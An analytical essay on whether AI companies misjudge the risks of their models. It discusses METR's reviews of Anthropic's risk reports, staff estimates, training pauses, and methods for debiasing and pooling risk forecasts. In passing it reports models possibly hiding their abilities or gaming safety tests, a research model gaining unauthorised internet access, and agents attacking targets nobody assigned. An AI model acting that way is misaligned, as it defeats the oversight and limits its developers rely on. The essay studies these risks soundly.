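The August report argues that the models probably can't do much serious harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker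 than the published evidence suggested.

The reason a risk is low matters as much as the rating. A parent may think a toddler is safe because the medicine cupboard has a good lock, when the lock is broken and the toddler is safe only because the cupboard is out of reach. The toddler will eventually grow tall enough to reach it. AI models are becoming more capable very quickly, so a company that relies on their limitations will soon need another reason to think they are safe.

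This looks more like overprecision than optimism bias. The reviewers mostly accepted Anthropic's estimate and disputed how much confidence its evidence could justify. But Anthropic also listed serious doubts of its own, which weakens the charge of overprecision somewhat. For example, its models might be better at hiding their abilities than it believes, or might notice more often that they are being tested.

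METR's reviews of a different danger, AI that automates AI research, offer slightly more support for the claim that Anthropic is too optimistic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which would mean that Anthropic had missed it.

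METR's agreement doesn't prove that the risk was low. The October reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. A bigger problem, which Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a safety test, it is hard to tell whether it is safe or has just learned to pass such tests.

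These reviews also cover only one company. A company that invites outside criticism of its reasoning may be less overconfident than others, so the findings may understate overconfidence across the industry.

### A high estimate from inside a company

Some developers think the danger is very large. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that both it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

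Hubinger was talking about future models. He thought the current risks were low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, but he worried that AI systems would improve themselves until they far surpassed people. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news report, adds that he knew of no way to align such systems and saw no clear sign that Anthropic was on course to find one.

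His estimate is compatible with Anthropic's rating. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% a year for the next three years and about 1.5% a year for the seven after that, the total over ten years would be about 10%, even though the risk today would be low. Hubinger had been an internal reviewer of the 2025 report that called the risk from the models of the time very low.

His estimate is higher than those of most outside forecasters, which counts against the idea that working at an AI company makes people blind to the danger. But he is one person, and his job attracts people who worry about AI. Executives and engineers may think differently, and his estimate could also be too high.

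AI developers might judge the danger accurately and still overrate their own power to reduce it. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone, and keeps working at a company that builds it, presumably believes that their own work makes this less likely. They may be right, but people get little feedback on whether such a belief is true, and it is a comfortable one to hold.

### Delays and pauses

Cotra notes that by September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

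Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident prompted the delay. In a comment on that post, Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safer.

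Companies that dismissed the danger would be unlikely to do these things. Still, OpenAI's pause followed a failure, so its containment was probably weaker than the company had thought. That is only mild evidence of overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated company will have some failures. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI had estimated the chance of such a breach beforehand at, say, 1%, and several more had followed.

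Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because a delay can hurt one company a lot while hardly slowing the industry.

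Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and that with the right choices people can make it "very small". Lifland thinks it would take many years, and that getting that much time would probably require an agreement with China. He would prefer companies to pause as soon as possible. Planners usually underestimate how long a difficult job will take, and Amodei is making this kind of estimate about his own industry. But neither he nor Lifland has a record of similar projects to go by.

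### Whether developers exaggerate the danger

Some critics think AI companies overstate the risks. Amodei says that people have accused Anthropic of hype and "doomerism", and of seeking rules that favour it over competitors. A company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that the product is powerful.

Anthropic does have such interests. Mowshowitz notes that by late October 2026 it had filed papers with the American financial regulator to prepare for selling shares to the public. He also discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted to regulate AI. He thinks it would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill.

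However, hype is a poor explanation for some of the evidence. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger said publicly that his own company had no clear path to solving the problem, which is unlikely to attract investors. Delaying a new model also costs money. An advertising motive seems more plausible for some claims about how fast AI will advance, such as Amodei's worry that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He may also be sincere about this, and the claim is specific enough to check.

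Franzen, a technology journalist, has different reasons for thinking the fear of extinction is overstated. He argues that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value our existence, and that people could use other AI systems to fight it. He worries more about people using AI to hurt one another. The argument about using AI for defence has some force, and Amodei also expects AI to be one of the best defences against dangerous AI. Franzen's claim that an intelligent system would value our existence is much weaker, because intelligent people often don't value what others value, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were very capable but pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

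### Bias or incentives

Incentives may explain the companies' behaviour better than bias does. Some developers say the danger is large and carry on, as the race model predicts of people who see the risk clearly and fear losing to a rival. We might attribute their haste to optimism if they thought the danger was negligible. Incentives can also encourage optimism, because a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong motive to believe that its safeguards work, just as promoters of railways and dams may come to believe their own cost estimates.

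Better evidence can help a company that honestly misjudges its safeguards, and Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could provide that evidence. Evidence would help less if a company already knows the risk but feels unable to slow down alone. To address that problem, Amodei proposes common limits on the pace of AI development, first among companies in democratic countries and then, if possible, with governments such as China's.

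## Adjusting AI forecasts and risk estimates for bias

Governments, customers and outside evaluators have to decide how far to trust other people's estimates of what AI will do. Any correction for bias has to start from the record of a particular kind of forecast. A general rule such as "halve every optimistic figure" won't work, because the errors have run in different directions. Forecasters expected too little of AI and too much of hydrogen, and software developers thought early AI tools were speeding them up when the tools were slowing them down.

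### A procedure that works in both directions

1. Name the quantity. State the event, the date, and how somebody will decide whether it happened.
2. Find the forecaster's record on that kind of question, including the forecasts that nobody quotes.
3. Choose a reference class of similar cases before working out what it implies.
4. Adjust the estimate in whichever direction the evidence points, and by less if there are few independent results.
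5. Write down the original estimate, the adjusted one and the reason for the change. Scoring both will show whether the adjustment helped.

If the quantity being forecast is badly defined, the other steps can be pointless. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by two computer scientists published by AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave this a 96% chance. But the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, so a government could accept the forecast and still learn little about whether AI will replace workers. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general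 intelligence exists. Anyone can check the answer, but it depends on one man's opinion. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm this, and experts gave 9%.

Forecasters should also state what precautions they assume when they estimate a risk. If a forecaster puts a risk at 1% because she expects strict regulation, her estimate doesn't show that regulation is unnecessary.

Suppose a forecaster has given a 20% chance to each of 40 AI milestones, and 16 of them (40%) happened on time. A chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3, so her odds should have been about 2.7 times as high. If she now gives another milestone a 5% chance, multiplying the odds by 2.7 raises it to about 12%. Had only four of the 40 happened, the same method would have lowered her 5% to about 2%.

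The full correction may be too large if the 16 successes had a common cause, as the early AI results in the 2022 tournament may have had. Multiplying her odds by 1.6 instead of 2.7 would be a reasonable compromise and would raise her 5% to about 8%.

*Forecasting Social Science* covers 53,298 forecasts of the results of research projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. A research funder could therefore scale the forecasts down and still use them to choose between projects. This record does not justify scaling down forecasts of AI progress, since those have mostly been too low.

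### Whether training improves calibration

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes judging methods of reducing bias by whether they improve calibration. That is a better test than whether people can list biases. But a forecaster can be well calibrated just by repeating the base rate, so researchers should also check the Brier score.

The best evidence that training improves forecasts comes from tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in skills such as using comparison classes and averaging independent evidence. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of the untrained forecasters. In the last year, trained forecasters also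 said which principles they had used, and the forecasts based on comparison classes were the most accurate. They may have used comparison classes mainly for questions where good ones were available, so this doesn't prove that using them made the forecasts more accurate.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice also found modest improvements in 153 business students' forecasts of American football after less than half an hour of training. But *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no benefit from feedback in two experiments with 610 and 871 people.

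Some calibration courses may simply make people less confident, which helps only if they were too confident before. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when they gave 90% ranges for the populations of cities, and underconfident when they judged which of two cities was larger. Afterwards, their overconfidence about the ranges had shrunk by 1.17 standard deviations, but their underconfidence about the comparisons had grown by 0.37. The study had no control group, so something other than the course may have contributed. Still, if the analysts had become better at judging what they knew, both errors should have shrunk.

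Even successful training may not work by removing bias. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) analysed data from the same tournaments and distinguished bias, which is predictable error, from noise, which is random error. In one of their examples, people forecast whether a fair coin will land heads twice in a row, which has a 25% chance. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is biased. Someone who says 0% or 50% depending on an unrelated coin toss will be right on average, but their forecasts are noisy. Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and identifying the most talented forecasters all improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. The business website Commoncog quotes Satopää as saying that only teamwork seemed to reduce bias.

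Removing average bias may also do little for accuracy. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked more than 6,000 American firms to forecast their sales over the next three months. The forecasts were 16% too optimistic on average, and only 18% of them came within 10% of the actual figure. The researchers then ran four randomised trials:

- Offering $400 for an accurate forecast cut the average optimism by about three-quarters. But each extra $100 raised the share of accurate forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points, because most of the error differed from firm to firm.
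- Showing owners their recent sales raised the share by about two points.
- Training had no measurable effect.
- Asking owners to think through different scenarios had no measurable effect either.

None of the improvements lasted until the next survey. The result for rewards suggests that some owners could be less optimistic when they had a reason to be.

### Premortems and independent review

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists possible reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein, who promoted the method in a 2007 article, wrote that this kind of exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for an outcome. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study Klein cited found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and did not assess their quality.

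Premortems lower people's confidence. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a large effect (0.81 standard deviations) among 53 students evaluating a plan for responding to a security breach. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports lower confidence across four studies of 2,345 people. However, people who did a premortem blamed more of their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, and did no more than others to improve their results. Collins describes a more encouraging study, in which 101 experienced managers and engineers looked for risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo. Compared with teams that used ordinary brainstorming, teams that used a premortem found more risks that experts judged both creative and plausible.

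A company about to release a powerful model could therefore benefit from a premortem. Someone who is sure that AI will end in disaster needs a different exercise, such as imagining that it is 2060 and AI has done no great harm, then listing the likely reasons. A forecaster who expects slow progress could imagine that AI reached a milestone five years early.

The value of independent review is harder to quantify. The result for teamwork is encouraging, since teammates can question one another's reasoning, but a forecasting team is very different from an auditor. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's argument, but not that their own estimates are more accurate. A company could test this by asking reviewers to estimate the chance of specific failures, such as a model escaping its containment within a year. The reviewers should answer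 before they see the company's figures, or they may only adjust those figures slightly. The company could then score both sets of forecasts against what happened.

### Pooling three estimates of AI risk

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.4%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is

(0.4% + 1% + 10%)/3 = 3.8%

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. We convert each probability to odds, multiply the three together and take the cube root:

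∛(0.00402 × 0.0101 × 0.111) = 0.0165

Odds of 0.0165 to 1 are a probability of about 1.6%.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right way to combine estimates depends on what they mean and how they are related. The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the estimates applies and each is equally likely to be that one. Imagine three bags in which 0.4%, 1% and 10% of the balls are red. If somebody picks a bag at random and draws a ball, the chance it is red is 3.8%, the mean of the three percentages. Estimates of AI risk are like this if the forecasters hold three rival theories, one of which is true, and each has correctly worked out what their theory implies.

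The geometric mean makes more sense if all three forecasters have the same evidence and misread it at random, so that each is as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It is also more sensitive to very low estimates. If the lowest forecaster changed 0.4% to 0.04%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 3.8% to 3.7%, but the geometric mean would halve, from 1.6% to 0.8%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats this sensitivity as an advantage, because experts may have good reasons for a low probability. The sensitivity is a drawback if the forecaster is careless with small numbers, as many people are. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, using the example of a person who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%.

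Both methods are wrong if the forecasters started from the same estimate and each then found separate evidence. For two forecasters with odds o₁ and o₂, who both started from a probability π, the correct rule is

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

With three forecasters, we multiply all three odds and square the last term. If all three had started at 1%, the combined estimate would be 4.2%. If they had started at 5%, it would be 0.16%. This is lower than any of the three estimates because two of the forecasters would have found strong evidence that AI is safer than they first thought.

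The choice of average can change a decision. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 2%. Someone who uses the arithmetic mean will take it, but someone who uses the geometric mean won't. If the threshold is 1%, both will. It is therefore best to publish the individual estimates along with any average.

The median and both means all keep any bias that the forecasters share. If a mistaken belief doubles all three estimates, it also roughly doubles both means. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias, but they were tested on geopolitical questions whose answers became known, whereas a market can't pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction.

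Some methods also move the average forecast further from 50%. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved tournament forecasts. Raising the pooled odds in the example to the power of 1.5 would lower the estimate from 1.6% to 0.2%. This adjustment helps if the pooled forecasts are too close to 50%, but nobody knows whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are.

### Whether advanced AI has a reference class

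AI as Normal Technology's essay objects that the procedure can't work for human extinction, because no past event is similar enough to serve as a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller ones. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* adds that people with enough data about asteroids will reach the same answer whatever they first believed, which isn't true of unprecedented catastrophes. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction. But those deaths reflect current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

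Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used several reference classes to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how he used it. The highest is almost 1,700 times the lowest, so a person could choose a class to support almost any view. The exercise still has some value, because he found that most classes did not support a better-than-even chance of doom.

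The objection holds for the final risk estimate but not for all of its inputs. The risk depends partly on how soon AI becomes very capable, and forecasters have a track record on that question. It also depends on how often companies fail to contain their systems, and companies could build a record of that by counting breaches. There is no close precedent for people trying to regain control of a system far more capable than they are.

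Suppose a forecaster's record on AI progress justifies a 60% chance that a particular kind of AI system will exist by 2035, but the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does exist could reasonably be anything from 0.5% to 20%. The overall chance of catastrophe from such a system could be anything from 0.3% to 12%. She should report that range, because a single figure would make her estimate look much more certain than it is.

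The essay also argues that a track record can't reveal whether somebody exaggerates tiny risks. It compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%, and estimates that their Brier scores would reliably show which was better only after about a trillion forecasts. But this assumes the two forecast different events. If both answered the same 1,000 questions about events with true chances spread evenly between 0% and 1%, the better forecaster would have the better score about 95% of the time. A tournament with many rare events could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration, although skill at predicting rare storms or coups might not carry over to AI.

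### Correcting only the conclusions one dislikes

AI as Normal Technology gives several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk of extinction, including that people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. The paper says in a footnote that there are also reasons they might underestimate it, but calls these less persuasive and doesn't discuss them, on the grounds that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their estimates. Correcting errors in only one direction creates a new bias, so this is a poor way to estimate a risk, though it may be a fair rule for deciding who has to make the case for a new law.

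The three estimates in the pooling example show how large this bias can be. A sceptic might discard the 10% because people who fear AI are drawn to AI safety work, leaving the other two with an arithmetic mean of 0.7%. A worried person might instead discard the 0.4% because superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, which would raise the mean to 5.5%. Both reasons are plausible, but the second mean is nearly eight times the first.

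One protection is to choose the adjustment rules before seeing the estimates and apply them to everyone. If selection is a reason to discount a worried safety researcher's estimate, it is also a reason to discount a hopeful AI founder's.

### When overconfidence benefits society

More accurate forecasts could slow progress if people start useful projects only because they misjudge their chances. Suppose a venture costs £1 million and has a 2% chance of success. If it succeeds, the founder receives £30 million, and society as a whole, including the founder, gains £100 million.

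founder's expected gain = 0.02 × 30 − 1 = −0.4

society's expected gain = 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1

A founder who knows the odds stays out, and society misses an expected gain of 1. If she believes her chance of success is 5%, she expects to gain 0.5 and goes ahead. On average, she loses 0.4 and everyone else together gains 1.4.

Overconfidence is useful only up to a point. With these payoffs, a venture benefits society if its true chance of success is above 1%, but benefits the founder only if the chance is above 3.3%. Founders who overestimate their chances by a factor of 3.3 will therefore start exactly the ventures that benefit society. Founders who overestimate them tenfold will also start ventures with a true chance between 0.33% and 1%, each with an expected loss to society of up to 0.67.

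A prize could achieve the same thing without overconfidence. If the government paid successful founders an extra 70, their reward would equal society's gain, and founders who judged their chances accurately would start every worthwhile venture. The case for overconfidence is stronger where nobody can measure the wider benefits well enough to set such a prize.

The calculation changes if each venture also has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss, L, that everybody shares:

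society's expected gain = 1 − 0.001 × L

The gain disappears when L reaches 1,000. If founders start 1,000 independent ventures, the chance that none of them causes the loss is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%.

Such a danger can go unnoticed for a long time. If L is 10,000, society loses an average of 9 per venture, but the first 100 ventures still have a 90% chance of causing no disaster. Investors would typically see two successes and 98 ordinary failures, and might conclude that bold ventures are worth funding.

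### Ordinary AI products

The argument that overconfidence drives progress therefore holds only when losses are limited, there are many separate attempts, other people gain, and feedback stops bad projects. A company selling AI software that books appointments meets most of these conditions. If it fails, the losses fall mainly on its investors, its staff and a few customers. Thousands of other companies are trying similar things, and competitors can copy whatever works. But other people may gain little if the product is much like 20 existing ones.

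Feedback is less reliable than it seems. Customers may misjudge how much a product helps them, as developers did in METR's first trial. The owners in Bloom and colleagues' study made poor forecasts even though they could check their own sales at any time. But a market can work even if founders learn nothing, because companies that can't sell their products eventually close.

These products may also be less independent than they look. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 0.1% chance of a serious security flaw. If the flaws are independent, an average of one product will be flawed. If all the products run on the same AI model and any flaw comes from that model, there is a 99.9% chance that none will be flawed and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average is still one, but a flaw in every product is far more likely.

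### Systems that could cause irreversible harm

The argument mostly fails for an AI system that could do irreversible harm. The loss has no obvious limit, and it includes the benefits of everything people could otherwise have done later. If society could have expected 1,000 more ventures worth 1 each, losing the chance to start them would alone bring L to 1,000.

More attempts can make matters worse. Only a few companies can build the most capable systems, and they use similar methods, so they may make the same mistakes. When their judgements differ, the most optimistic company may act first, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Safety tests and lesser incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, provide some feedback, but a catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it.

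The strongest argument for boldness is that other people may gain from it. If a successful venture were worth 1,000 to society instead of 100, the expected gain before counting any catastrophe would be 19, and L would have to reach 19,000 to cancel it. So the benefits of advanced AI could justify some risk, but judging how much requires an accurate estimate of that risk. Society may benefit when developers are overconfident that a product will sell, but overconfidence that the underlying model is safe makes it easier for them to accept a bad gamble.

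### The cost of too much caution

Excessive caution also causes losses. If a safety review added 1.5 to the cost of each harmless venture in the example, none would be worth starting. Society would then forgo an expected gain of 1,000 from 1,000 ventures, equal to the loss that cancelled the gains from the risky ones.

For advanced systems, the main drawback of caution is delay. Suppose a new system would prevent 10,000 deaths a year through better medicine, but might also cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people. Delaying it by a year saves lives overall only if the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Lowering the chance from 1% to 0.8% would save 20,000 lives on average, twice the 10,000 deaths the delay would fail to prevent, but lowering it only to 0.99% would save just 1,000.

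People could misjudge the value of a delay in either direction. A worried person may overestimate how much researchers would learn in a year, and a developer may overestimate how many lives the system would save. A delay could also increase the risk if a less careful company takes the lead. But a government can usually end a delay when better evidence arrives, and it can't undo an extinction, which is a good reason to accept some delay when the estimates are very uncertain. The patients who die in the meantime can't be brought back either, however. Supporters of a delay should therefore forecast what researchers will achieve during it, and opponents should forecast the benefits of going ahead, so that others can score both forecasts.
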